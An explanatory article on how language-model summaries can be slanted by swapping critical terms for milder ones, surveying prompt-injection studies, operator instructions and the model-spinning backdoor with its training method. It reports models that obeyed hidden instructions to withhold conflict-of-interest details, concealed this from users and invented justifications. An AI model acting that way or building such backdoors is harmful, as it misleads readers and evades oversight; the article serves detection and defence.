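# Subtle Term Substitution in Language Model Summaries and How to Detect It

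## What is subtle term substitution in a summary?

Subtle term substitution is a way of manipulating the summaries that language models write. It replaces an important word from the original document, such as "fatal" or "concealed", with a milder one, such as "serious" or "managed", and leaves the rest of the summary unchanged. The topic is part of language model security and draws on research on media slant and on the accuracy of automatic summaries. Few researchers have studied exactly this manipulation, so most of the evidence comes from related problems: accidental bias in summaries, models with hidden behaviour, and documents with hidden instructions.

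A language model produces text piece by piece, at each step choosing among continuations that its training has made likely. To get a summary, a user gives the model a document (the source) and asks for a shorter text with the same main content. In many services the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see. Some summarising programs are extractive, meaning they copy whole sentences from the source. Language models usually write abstractive summaries, which *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes as paraphrases composed from scratch with the document as a reference. The model therefore chooses every word in such a summary, including the word it uses for the most serious term in the source.

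Acceptable summaries of the same source can differ widely in wording. *TLDR* (2020) compared pairs of very short summaries of the same scientific papers, one by the paper's author and one based on a peer reviewer's comments. On average, the two shared 15.0% of their distinct words and only 0.7% of their three-word sequences. *References Matter* (2025) scored human summaries of the same text against each other on a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap, and the averages for three collections were between about 25 and 29.

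*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) concludes that when a task has several plausible outputs, an attacker can make the model favour the ones that suit him, and the result still passes as competent work. This is impossible in a task with a single correct answer, such as labelling parts of speech, because any other answer is wrong.

### Four conditions and an invented example

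Term substitution, in the narrow sense that matters here, requires four things:

1. The source contains a critical term, meaning a word or phrase that carries severity, blame, certainty or a negative judgement.
2. The summary contains the same fact, with a milder or more favourable term in place of the critical one.
3. Names, numbers, length and structure stay as they would be in an honest summary.
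4. Someone arranged the change.

A reader can check most of this against the source, but can't tell from the text whether the change was deliberate. So it helps to have a separate word, "softening", for the effect on meaning, whether or not anyone intended it.

Models often soften language without any known adversary. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) audited 41,331 summaries of US political news from the built-in summarisers of three web browsers. Of the articles with negative language, 34.8% received a more neutral summary. The audit measured the tone of whole texts, so it does not distinguish swapping a word from dropping an angry paragraph. It also could not determine why the tone changed, and lists model design, system prompts, safety policies and interface choices as possible causes to test in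 future. The change would count as arranged if an operator had instructed the model to tone the news down, but not if it were a habit left over from training, and the summaries could be identical in both cases. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) likewise notes that covert slant in general can emerge as a side effect of training or be planted by somebody.

A single softened word is weak evidence of intent, because accidental drift can make wording either milder or stronger. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most models changed the framing of the source in 14.5% to 16% of summaries. Some summaries of news interviews went from negative to neutral and others from neutral to negative, while the most common shift in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization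 of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that models inflated claims, with the odds of a broad generalisation nearly five times as high in model summaries of research as in human ones.

The following example is invented. Suppose that the report of an inquiry into a manufacturer uses the words "concealed", "fatal" and "misled". An honest one-sentence summary might be:

"The firm concealed a fatal defect and misled inspectors for years."

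The altered summary is:

"The firm managed a serious defect and engaged inspectors for years."

The two sentences have eleven words each and differ in only three. Replacing "concealed" with "managed" removes the secrecy and the implication that the firm knew what it was hiding, and it suggests that the firm had the defect under control. Replacing "fatal" with "serious" omits the deaths. This is the least false of the three changes, because a fatal defect is also serious, but "serious" covers many defects that never killed anybody. Replacing "misled" with "engaged" removes the deception and says only that the firm was in contact with the inspectors. The words "for years" are unchanged, but they now suggest a long, orderly relationship instead of making the offence worse.

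### What a milder word can weaken

Softenings differ in what they take away. The examples in this table are invented as well.

| What becomes weaker | Wording in the source | Wording in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | a fatal defect | a serious defect |
| Blame | the operator caused the spill | the operator experienced the spill |
| Certainty | tests proved contamination | tests suggested contamination |
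| Legal category | the director paid bribes | the director paid commissions |
| Moral judgement | cruel treatment of detainees | strict treatment of detainees |

The types overlap. "Misled" implies both blame and moral judgement, so replacing it can weaken both. Legal category has its own row because legal terms have consequences outside the text. Replacing "bribe" with "commission", for example, presents an offence as a business expense.

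Evaluators already have detailed questions about substitutions that change how certain a claim sounds. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) contains a six-question checklist for summaries, including a question about whether the differences between words such as "likely", "possible" and "certain" have survived. Four of the six questions are about summaries that sound surer than the source. To catch softening, such as a change from "proved" to "suggested", a checklist of this kind would need matching questions about summaries that sound less sure. The taxonomy of Srivastav and colleagues comes closer to covering softening. It has a category for strategic vagueness, in which a text uses hedges such as "possibly" and "some experts believe" to avoid making a claim that someone could refute.

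There is evidence that models shift judgements towards approval without being asked to. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), models wrote replacements for sentences in which researchers cite other work. Where the human sentence contrasted with the cited work, the model's version was supportive in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, depending on the model. The opposite change, from supportive to contrasting, happened in 3.6% to 7.6%. These percentages don't apply to summaries, because the models were filling in a citation sentence and did not have to preserve a given text, but judgements in summaries probably shift in the same direction.

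### Omission, quotation, falsehood and praise

A summary can give a similar slant in other ways. Omission leaves a fact out, as in "The firm concealed a fatal defect", which doesn't mention the inspectors. A falsehood contradicts the source, as in "The firm reported the defect to inspectors". Added praise, such as "the widely respected firm", introduces material that isn't in the source. Term substitution keeps the fact but changes how serious it sounds. There is no sharp line between term substitution and falsehood. "Engaged inspectors" is arguably true, since a firm can hardly mislead inspectors without dealing with them, but "managed" comes close to a lie.

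Researchers who classify accidental errors in summaries make similar distinctions. *TofuEval* (2024) has a category called "nuanced meaning shift" for paraphrases whose words have a different sense, such as "make a request" for "make a recommendation". *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) separates "changed meaning" from missed content and added content. Its annotators checked 192 summaries of conversations, with no planted errors, and most of the error types that involve wrong or added content appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of the summaries. But "changed meaning" also includes exaggeration, questions rewritten as statements, and plain mistakes like "tofu" for "mushroom", so its frequency can't be used to estimate how common softening is.

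Selective quotation has a historical example in software. Jachim, Sharevski and Pieroni (2021), in *TL;DR*, built what they called the Out-of-Context Summarizer, which slants a news article to the left or the right without changing a word of it. They trained a classifier on sentences from Vox, a liberal outlet, and Breitbart, a conservative one, so that for any new sentence it gives a probability p of coming from the chosen side. The program then scores every sentence in an article as

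score = pˣ × (n₁ + n₂ + … )

where each n is the number of times that one of the sentence's words occurs in the whole article. The sum favours sentences about the article's main subject and the factor pˣ favours sentences with the desired slant. A further factor holds back very long sentences. The exponent x works as a dial, and the researchers note that an adversary could turn it up gradually.

The program made two summaries of one article on election funding in The Hill, a centrist outlet. The liberal summary opens with the "heroic efforts" of election workers and includes the view that paying for elections should not fall to businesses or wealthy individuals. The conservative one ends with the "critical role" of private donors. The classifier distinguished Breitbart sentences from Vox sentences with 93% precision and 93% recall, but those figures do not measure how the summaries affected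 readers.

Slanting by selection is hard to catch by checking the article, because every sentence of both summaries appears there. But it only works if the article contains suitable sentences. An inquiry report that uses "concealed" throughout has no milder sentence to select. Term substitution doesn't have this limit, but it introduces a word that a reader could look for in the source and not find. Jachim and colleagues left summaries with new wording to future work.

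### Hard cases

Plain-language rewriting for patients replaces technical words on purpose, and using "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" doesn't soften the meaning. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) give a workable test in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*. They accepted a paraphrase as faithful if it preserved a finding's condition, location, severity and certainty. By this test, "mild enlargement" is an acceptable replacement for an exact measurement.

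Models often fail this test even without an adversary. The same researchers changed words in radiology reports, such as "mild" to "severe", and checked whether the change reached the patient's summary. They call these edits "term substitution" too, but here the swap is in the source, and a faithful summary should reflect it. GPT-5-mini, the best of six models, failed to reflect 21.2% of the changed descriptors and 22.3% of the changed expressions of certainty, against 8.1% of the changed disease terms. It failed in 24 of 46 cases for the word "suspicious", and losing that word softens the summary. A language model did the checking, so some of these failures may be the checker's errors. Human experts would not settle every case either, since two radiologists who rated 105 pairs of reports and summaries reached an agreement score of only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

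A house style that avoids loaded words is a harder case because someone did arrange the change. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) used two briefs for the same kind of article, one asking for a factual and neutral tone and the other for a summary that mirrors the author's bias. Both aims are legitimate, but avoiding a word becomes a problem when it removes a fact. Replacing "regime" with "government" removes only an attitude, while replacing "were killed" with "died" removes the killing. A style rule that requires "died" in such cases meets all four conditions, even if its motive is respectable.

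A style rule also becomes suspect when it is applied unevenly. Xia and colleagues found that Microsoft's Edge browser called its summary "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. They suspect that Edge tones down pro-Republican material more strongly. But they also found that the articles praise and criticise the two parties in different ways, which explains part of the asymmetry in all three browsers.

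When a source exaggerates, a milder word in the summary can look like a correction, as when an article calls a two-day shipping delay "catastrophic" and the summary calls it "disruptive". Xia and colleagues found clickbait or sensationalism in only about 2% of articles, but 86.6% of those articles received summaries free of it, which they count as better writing. The details in the source can usually show whether a milder word is accurate. If it fits them, no fact is lost and the change is not subtle term substitution. If the source reports deaths, however, "catastrophic" is part of the content. When the details are missing, the summariser can keep the strong word and attribute it to the author.

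### Who could arrange it

Four parties can cause a term substitution, and each controls a different step between the document and the reader.

Whoever writes the source controls only that document. If a firm writes "managed" in its own report, a summary that uses "managed" is faithful and there is no substitution, because the report never contained the critical term. The firm becomes an adversary when it has to publish the damaging word for regulators or a court, and hides instructions in the same document for any model that processes the document. This is called indirect prompt injection.

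The operator of the service writes the system prompt, picks the model and can process the text before and after the model sees it. These choices can affect every user at once. Srivastav and colleagues cite reports of mental-health apps whose prompts made them promote drug sales without telling users this was advertising. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) shows how far an instruction can change a summary's wording. Models summarised court opinions in assigned roles, and in the roles of defence, plaintiff and respondent, their summaries stayed relatively close to the opinion in meaning but shared fewer word pairs with it. Both measures are averages over whole texts and cannot show which words were lost, but an operator trying to substitute terms unnoticed would want this pattern.

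The supplier of the model or its training data acts earlier. He can train in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a word, a name or a topic. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summarisation model produces normal summaries unless the text mentions a chosen name. The supplier can do this without ever seeing the documents being summarised. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe an adversary who is both supplier and operator, because he runs such a model himself and posts the results on social media.

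Finally, an intermediary that relays the answer, such as a reseller of model access or a browser extension, controls the finished text. It doesn't need to influence the model, which may have written a faithful summary.

### Why the output looks unchanged

Readers can spot the swaps in seconds when they compare the two versions of the invented sentence, but the reader of a real summary has only one version. "The firm managed a serious defect and engaged inspectors for years" is grammatical, plausible and unremarkable, and nothing in it shows that the original said "concealed".

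Asking for a second summary helps less than one might expect, because two faithful summaries of the same document already differ in most of their wording, so a milder verb is hard to notice. Only the source is certain to contain the critical term, but summarising tools are meant to save people from opening it. Xia and colleagues remark that this leaves users of browser summaries with little reason or means to find the errors.

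## How can instructions or source documents make a model soften its words?

An adversary can get softened summaries from an ordinary model without retraining it or editing the finished text, by influencing what the model reads before it writes. The operator of a service can set a role or a preferred vocabulary in the system prompt. Someone who writes a source document can place instructions in it, which is called indirect prompt injection. Neither method changes the model, so someone who tests it in another service or on another document may find nothing unusual.

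### Why a model obeys

Take a service that summarises inquiry reports. Between the report and the summary, the following happens:

1. The service joins its system prompt, the user's request and the report into one long text, usually with markers between the parts.
2. The model processes this text as a single sequence. Each word that it then writes can depend on anything in the sequence, including any sentence of the report.
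3. The model's training has made it likely to follow instructions. The markers, and extra training on them, make it less likely to obey a sentence inside the report, but they don't rule it out.
4. An instruction about tone changes the odds between words. Without it, "concealed" might be the most likely verb after "The firm". After a request for measured language, "managed" becomes more likely, and the rest of the sentence can stay as it was.

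Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, attribute a source document's ability to instruct a model to the way applications combine text. Applications put the developer's instructions and outside material into one context of ordinary language, with no reliable way to keep them separate. An operator doesn't need to exploit this weakness, because the system prompt is meant to contain instructions and the model is meant to follow them.

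A request about tone also looks legitimate, because editors, lawyers and teachers ask for restrained language every day. An instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger, by contrast, is suspicious in any document. It is impossible to tell from a tone request alone whether following it will remove insults or facts.

None of the experiments described below counted how many critical terms a model replaced. One compared the wording of summaries with that of the source, but only as an average over whole texts. The others measured whether the model obeyed an instruction, whether it left out certain facts, or how much a rating changed.

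### Roles and vocabulary set by the operator

The most detailed evidence on instructed slant comes from law. For *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer used 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal cases and half private disputes. Two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each summarised every decision once without a role, once as a judge, and once as a lawyer for each side, producing 1,600 summaries in total. The prosecutor's prompt included a duty to consider facts for and against the accused. The defence attorney's prompt required arguments for the client, supporting facts, and replies to likely counterarguments.

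The researchers first checked whether a role has a stable effect. They had o1 write three summaries for each role and decision. Another model then rated each summary for bias from 0 to 10, based on what it left out compared with an expert's summary on a law blog. Ratings within a role did not differ significantly. Summaries written in the role of judge averaged about 6.5, and those written as the defence, plaintiff or respondent attorney averaged about half a point higher. An operator who sets a role can therefore expect much the same slant each time, although the role's effect on this scale is small.

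For the main test, AI judges (language models that assess the output of language models) listed the facts in each decision, labelled them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one side, and checked which of them appeared in the summary. The measure was

favourability bias = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

In criminal cases, the scores measured how much the summaries favoured the defence. The defence attorney's summaries scored 0.012 with one judge model and 0.041 with the other, while the prosecutor's scored 0.001 and 0.019. These gaps of one or two percentage points were smaller than the variation across the combinations of models. Summaries with no role favoured the defence slightly more than the defence attorney's did, scoring 0.047 and 0.048. The two roles differed more clearly on the court's reasoning, where the defence attorney's summaries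 were about seven points more favourable to the defence than the prosecutor's.

Human readers saw a much stronger slant. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the decisions. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. This result rests on five criminal cases, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. But it suggests that counting facts misses much of what makes a summary partisan. Some of what it misses must be the rebuttals the prompt required, and some may be word choice.

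The study can't separate the two. It counted a fact as included if the summary gave its meaning, even in paraphrase, so "managed a serious defect" could count as "concealed a fatal defect". The researchers leave hedging and the language of certainty for later work. The lower share of word pairs in the attorneys' summaries doesn't separate them either. With Llama, the defence attorney's summaries scored 0.097 and the prosecutor's 0.138, but summaries written without any role scored 0.085. The model evidently moves away from the court's wording even without a partisan role, and the stricter format in the prompts for judge and prosecutor may have kept it closer.

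A rule about vocabulary would be better suited to term substitution than an instruction to play a role. If a model is told to write as a defence attorney, the purpose is obvious, and the summary's structure changes along with its words. A rule to describe companies' conduct in non-accusatory terms changes only the words, and anyone who read it would probably take it for house style. The Swiss results make it plausible that a model would follow such a rule consistently, but they don't show how often it would replace "concealed" with "managed", or whether it would leave names and numbers unchanged.

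The same study warns that models with a memory of past conversations may infer a user's role and adapt to it without any instruction, though its experiments did not test this. If models do this, a defence lawyer could receive softened summaries that no operator had asked for.

### Instructions inside the document

Web pages contain text that visitors never see, such as comments in the code, descriptions for search engines and words in a transparent font. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 282 simple pages, half of them clean and half with an instruction hidden by one of eight methods. They gave each page's code and visible text to two models and asked for a one-paragraph summary. A person who inspected the summaries found signs that the instruction had taken effect in 41 of 140 cases for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 22 of 140 for Google's Gemma 9B. All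 the successes came from four of the methods: page descriptions, comments, transparent text and, in two cases, a hidden script.

The only printed example is an instruction to write like a pirate, and Llama's summary of a page of customer reviews opens with "Avast ye, matey!" This shows that a hidden request can change the style of a summary while the model still summarises, but the example couldn't test whether a model would choose "serious" over "fatal", because the reviews consisted of meaningless business phrases.

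The study's automatic scores are also hard to interpret. Summaries of the clean and altered pages had an average similarity in meaning of about 0.70 for both models, although Llama followed the hidden instructions almost twice as often as the other model. Verma and Yadav did not report how similar two summaries of the same clean page are, so the figure can't be attributed to the hidden text.

Khodayari and colleagues found much lower rates with instructions that other people had written. They took 100 injected instructions from real web pages and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats, which gave 5,200 runs. Models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text and in 1.1% when given its code. Small models were the most susceptible, at 8% on plain text. The researchers attribute the effect of format to the loss of code that shows a sentence was invisible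 on the page, which makes the sentence look like any other in plain text.

The gap between 29% and 4% may be partly due to the kind of instruction used. Most of the instructions on real pages try to replace the task, for instance with an order to return random numbers or tell a story, so a model that obeys has to abandon the summary. A model can follow the pirate instruction, or a request for milder words, and still write the summary, so a request for milder words might succeed more than 4% of the time. However, the two studies used different models and pages, and nobody has tested this explanation directly. Khodayari and colleagues also counted a success only when the model followed the instruction instead of summarising, so a softened summary would not have counted.

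Some authors had reportedly hidden requests for praise in their scientific papers, in case a reviewer gave the paper to a language model. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested such requests in longer documents by having ten models review 1,000 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed three versions of each paper: one unaltered, one with a short note that called the paper very good and requested high scores, and one with a note to the opposite effect. GPT-5-mini recommended acceptance for 54% of the unaltered papers, 100% of those with the favourable note and none of those with the hostile one. Human reviewers had given positive ratings in 43% of cases.

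Three of the ten models hardly reacted, but 56% to 70% of their ratings were not on the conference's scale. Keuper suspects that the other models are easier to manipulate because they can follow instructions precisely. If so, a model that summarises better could also be more likely to soften its words when instructed to.

The reviews also included a summary of the paper, which the notes barely affected. Keuper measured this with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The models' summaries were almost as close to the human summaries as the human summaries were to each other, whichever note the paper carried. The notes did measurably change the lists of strengths and weaknesses.

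The experiment shows that a summary can look normal while the judgement next to it has been manipulated, but it can't show whether the summary's wording was softened. It therefore does not establish that summaries resist injection. The notes asked for scores and for emphasis on strengths or weaknesses, and did not mention the summary. A paper's account of its own method also contains few critical terms. And because an embedding condenses the whole passage into one set of numbers, replacing a single word may barely change those numbers.

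### Requests to protect someone

*The Confidence Vulnerability* (Phan, 2026), an independent study, contains the instructions closest to softening. Phan invented two drug papers whose authors had serious conflicts of interest, and added an instruction to each for summarising systems to withhold the details of those conflicts. The justification was possible unfair damage to researchers' reputations in one paper and made-up editorial policies in the other. When simply asked to summarise, 12 of 17 model configurations complied with the instruction. The five that caught the manipulation were not consistently the newest or most capable, and a model built for reasoning was among those that complied.

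In the most common outcome, the model followed the instruction and hid this from the user with neutral professional language. In a follow-up experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview summarized a paper that gave precise figures for its conflicts of interest. In all ten runs with the editorial-policy wording, the summary said only that several authors had financial relationships with the sponsor and that the article contained the full disclosures. That sentence is true and keeps the topic, but a reader can't tell how serious the conflicts were. It isn't term substitution in the narrow sense, because it omits the figures.

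The follow-up kept the paper the same and varied only the instruction. On the most susceptible model, the appeal to care succeeded in every run and the appeal to authority in 35%. In the working it recorded before one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 described the appeal to care as "a legitimate request in the document itself". Gemini 3 Flash Preview invented new arguments for not disclosing the conflicts. When the appeal to care did not address AI systems directly, the details were missing in 30% of runs, with no mention of the instruction in either the working or the answer. This never happened on matching papers without the instruction. Reading a model's working may therefore not reveal why it left out the details.

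These results are tentative. The main study has about 350 runs, with as few as two for some combinations of model, document and request, and the follow-up has about 251. Phan used the public apps, where companies can change the model or its system prompt without notice. Two models that detected the manipulation in an early round missed it when he repeated the test. He also developed the work with help from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models, the same three families he was testing. The rates for single models could easily change in a larger study. The effect of wording is better supported, since it appeared in all five models in the follow-up.

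Phan measured whether the conflicts of interest reached the reader, not how the model worded them. But if a model will withhold a whole disclosure to protect someone's reputation, it would probably comply more readily with a request to describe the same facts gently, because that is a smaller change.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) documented companies that add their own instructions to requests for summaries. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests, from 31 companies, that also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. The companies were real businesses in fields that included health and finance. Free software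 makes such buttons easy to add.

These requests were meant to alter the assistant's memory and, through it, later recommendations. Microsoft does not report that any of them changed the wording of a summary, and its examples of harm, such as a news digest that leans on one outlet, are hypothetical. The figure of 50 is the number of attempts, and their effect varied with the assistant and over time. Still, the same method could be used to soften a summary by replacing the sentence about memory with one about tone.

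Injected instructions also appear on ordinary web pages, but rarely. In a collection of 1.2 billion web addresses, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 of them on 9,676 pages. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387, of which about 87% were invisible to visitors. Most were meant to disrupt AI systems, keep them from reusing content or expose them as bots. Only 502 tried to force a positive review, the purpose closest to softening.

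The true number of attempts to soften a model's words could be higher, because the search started from known attack phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and close variants. A polite request for balanced language would not have matched. The researchers say their method may miss implicit instructions, instructions in other languages and new forms of attack.

### Defences at the input, and what they leave open

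The most direct defence is to separate instructions from data. The service labels the document as source material and trains or configures the model to ignore commands in it. Microsoft lists this among its safeguards, along with filters for known attack patterns. It reports that some earlier attacks on its assistant no longer work, but gives no success rates. The defence doesn't stop an operator who wants softer summaries, because the operator's requests are genuine instructions. It is also weak against "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the text behind them enters the conversation as if the user had typed it.

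In six runs, Khodayari and colleagues saw a model identify an injected instruction and obey it anyway, for example by switching to German. Keeping the page's code, so that the model can see which parts are hidden, lowered compliance in their test but made many pages too long for some of the models. Errors ended 20.3% of the runs on page code, against 0.7% on plain text, so part of the apparent resistance was failure to produce a summary.

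Filters that look for suspicious words miss a request for a calm tone. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for terms such as "remember" and "trusted source", which suit the campaign it found but don't appear in such a request. A filter broad enough to catch the request would also remove legitimate notes, like the one in a third document of Phan's that asked summarisers to keep a statement about the authors' conflict of interest.

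Showing hidden text to the user, or keeping it from the model, would deal with most of the injections found so far. Keuper put white text and tiny text into PDF files and tried several ways of reading them. ChatGPT and the tools that extract text directly from the file picked up both. Google's Gemini app did not, and neither did a tool that worked from an image of the page, as a human reader does. Converting a document to an image first is therefore a simple precaution. It doesn't help when the instruction is in ordinary print, such as in a paragraph on responsible reporting that a human reader would skim past. A website can also send one version of a page to AI systems and another to people, so a user who opens the page to check it will see nothing wrong.

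Users can ask how trustworthy a paper is instead of asking for a summary. When Phan did this, three models that had previously complied exposed the problem in 39 of 40 runs, though the weakest model tested still accepted the invented papers as trustworthy. Asking for a summary written "safely" made the problem worse in four models, because they took safety to mean protecting the researchers, as the document had suggested. Asking about trustworthiness also produces an assessment of the document rather than a summary, which is of limited use to someone who needs to know what an inquiry found.

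When an operator's instructions soften a model's words, the main remedy is for the operator to publish the system prompt, or at least its rules on role and vocabulary. Readers would then know that a summary was written for the defence, or that the service avoids accusatory language, and journalists or regulators could object to a rule that turns "were killed" into "died". But readers could not tell from a general rule which words were changed in a particular summary. They would also have to trust that the published version is the one in use, and that the operator does not add a sentence for certain clients. An auditor would need the complete text that the service sends to the model to check this.

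## How can softening be trained into a model?

Training can cause a model to soften its summaries even when the system prompt is harmless and the document hides no instructions. Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to use each word. Anyone who trains the model or supplies some of its training data can influence those likelihoods, and can use a backdoor to limit the effect to documents that contain a trigger.

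An adversary builds an ordinary backdoor by training a model on two sets of examples. One set pairs normal inputs with correct outputs, and the other pairs inputs that contain a trigger with whatever output the adversary wants. An image classifier trained this way might label every picture correctly except those with a certain pattern of pixels. Someone who tests it without knowing the pattern will find nothing wrong.

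In most backdoors the trigger causes an error, such as a false label, a mistranslated word or a fixed sentence unrelated to the input. Anyone who knows the right answer can recognise the error. A slanted summary is harder to recognise because it can still be acceptable as a summary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a backdoor that produces such summaries a meta-backdoor. The model must do its main task well, and when the trigger is present, its output must also meet a second condition, such as sounding positive.

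### Model spinning and its two objectives

An adversary could train a summariser on many articles that mention a certain politician, each paired with a flattering summary. In 2021, somebody would have had to write those summaries by hand, because the adversary did not yet have a program that could write them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method, model spinning, avoids the need for handwritten flattering summaries by using a second model as a critic.

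The critic is a classifier that reads a text and gives a verdict, such as "positive" or "negative". The summariser has to learn to write good summaries and also to get the desired verdict whenever the article contains the trigger. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from its target. Model spinning uses a weighted sum of four losses:

loss = α·S + (1 − α)·V* + (1/c)·[α·S* + (1 − α)·V]

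An asterisk marks articles that contain the trigger.

- S is the error in summaries of ordinary articles, compared with summaries written by people.
- V* is the distance from the desired verdict, such as "positive", for articles with the trigger.
- S* is the error in summaries of articles with the trigger.
- V is the distance from the opposite verdict, such as "negative", for ordinary articles.

The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the quality of the summaries against the critic's rating. S* keeps the summaries of trigger articles accurate, and V stops the slant from spreading to ordinary articles. The constant c scales both down. When the researchers removed S* and V, the critic rated nearly all summaries of trigger articles as positive, but those summaries had almost no words in common with the human ones. The model had evidently learned to write text that the critic rates as positive,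 whatever the article was about.

The method also needs articles that contain the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took existing articles, found a name that appeared in both the article and its summary, and replaced it with the trigger in both. When they put the trigger only in the article, the model learned never to mention it in a summary.

### How the verdict reaches the summariser

Connecting the two models is difficult because the critic takes words as input, while the summariser, during training, outputs only probabilities for words. Picking the most probable word at each position would give the critic words to evaluate, but a slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen word the same, so training couldn't use the critic's verdict to work out in which direction to adjust them.

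Model spinning solves this with pseudo-words:

1. For each position in the summary, the summariser gives every word in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The critic represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers. The method averages these lists, weighted by the summariser's probabilities. The result is a pseudo-word, a blend of all the words that could stand in that position.
3. The critic reads the row of pseudo-words and gives its verdict.
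4. The training program works backwards from the verdict, through the critic, to the probabilities. It then adjusts the summariser's weights and leaves the critic as it was.

Suppose the summariser gives "concealed" a probability of 60% and "managed" 40% after "The firm". The pseudo-word is 0.6 times the embedding of "concealed" plus 0.4 times that of "managed". If a larger share of "managed" would make the critic's verdict more positive, training shifts some probability to that word. S* has the opposite effect if the human summary uses "concealed".

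The method changes the odds of all words at once, so the model still chooses words that suit the article, and different articles get different favourable words. Favourable phrases from a fixed list would look out of place in many articles and would be easy to find once somebody had seen a few of them.

### What the attack achieved

The main experiments used BART, a summarisation model, and XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with short summaries. BART has 140 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The critic was a sentiment classifier trained on Yelp reviews. The attack took little compute. In an earlier version of the work, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), a single experiment took 22 hours on one graphics card.

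On articles containing the trigger "Twitter", the critic rated 69.5% of the altered model's summaries positive, compared with 41.2% of the original model's. ROUGE-1, which scores a summary from 0 to 100 on how many words it shares with a human-written one, fell from 41.7 to 39.3. On articles without the trigger, the altered model scored 41.7, the same as the original, and the critic rated 40.2% of its summaries positive, so a buyer's tests on ordinary news would probably not have revealed the change.

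The researchers tried fifteen triggers for positive summaries, including common words, rare words, pairs of words and invented names. The table lists six of them.

| Trigger | Type | ROUGE-1 | Positive summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 41.7 | 41.2% |
| Twitter | common word | 39.3 | 69.5% |
| Mozilla | rare word | 39.3 | 70.7% |
| Mark De Man | invented name | 39.7 | 68.0% |
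| United Nations | common pair | 40.9 | 50.9% |
| Studebaker | rare word | 40.9 | 50.2% |
| David Attenborough | rare pair | 41.0 | 49.6% |

Eight of the fifteen triggers raised the positive share by more than 20 points, and the other seven raised it by about 8 to 11. Word frequency doesn't explain the gap, since "Mozilla" and "Studebaker" are both rare. The invented names are all in the stronger group, which suggests that an adversary could prepare a model for a product that isn't on the market yet.

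These percentages probably overstate the attack's success, because the classifier that scored the summaries was also the critic in training. A model can learn to score well with one classifier without sounding equally positive to people. For example, one spun summary begins "A badass lion has escaped", wording that might count as praise in a restaurant review but is odd in a news report.

The printed examples also show that model spinning can select other facts or change numbers, which is not term substitution in the narrow sense. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give a summary of a flood report in which about 1,000 people had to leave their homes. With the trigger in the article, the summary says instead that firefighters rescued four farmers. In another pair, places with "some of the most deprived communities in Scotland" become home to some of the country's biggest employers. In a third, the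 price of a company changes from "an undisclosed sum" to £1.5bn.

Many summaries of articles containing the trigger stayed negative. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this to where the trigger occurs in the article and to some events being so bad that no coherent summary of them is positive. The second reason may matter less for softening, because a sentence can soften an event without being positive, as in "The firm managed a serious defect."

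On other collections, the positive share rose by 23.5 points for summaries of chat conversations but by only 2.5 points for one large news collection. For patents, it rose from 83.6% to 91.7% with the trigger and fell to 44.3% without it. The loss V probably caused that fall, because it pushes summaries of ordinary texts towards the negative verdict. A drop of nearly 40 points on ordinary texts would be easy to notice, so an adversary would have to balance the four losses carefully.

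The same method worked on translation but reduced quality more. In translations from German to English, the share of outputs with the desired sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, while BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, fell from 39.4 to 32.1. From Russian, the share rose from 34.5% to 48.1% and BLEU fell from 29.7 to 25.2. The researchers attribute the loss of quality partly to short texts, in which changing a single word can alter the meaning. A translator also has less freedom than a summariser, because every statement in the source needs a counterpart. In one example, a lion that had escaped from a wildlife park became "a disgraced lion". This one-word change is much closer to term substitution than the flood summary is, although it makes the wording harsher.

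### Slant that spreads through training data

A model can acquire the slant from its training data, even if its developer never uses the adversary's model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a spun model to summarise XSum articles with the trigger, kept the summaries that were both positive and close to the human version, and added almost 80,000 of them to the normal training data. A clean BART model trained on this mixture wrote positive summaries for 53.7% of articles with the trigger, about 12 points more than the original model. The slant was weaker when a developer started with a spun model and trained it further on clean data. The positive share was 47.6% if the adversary had spun a general model before it learned to summarise, and 44.8% if the adversary had spun a finished summariser.

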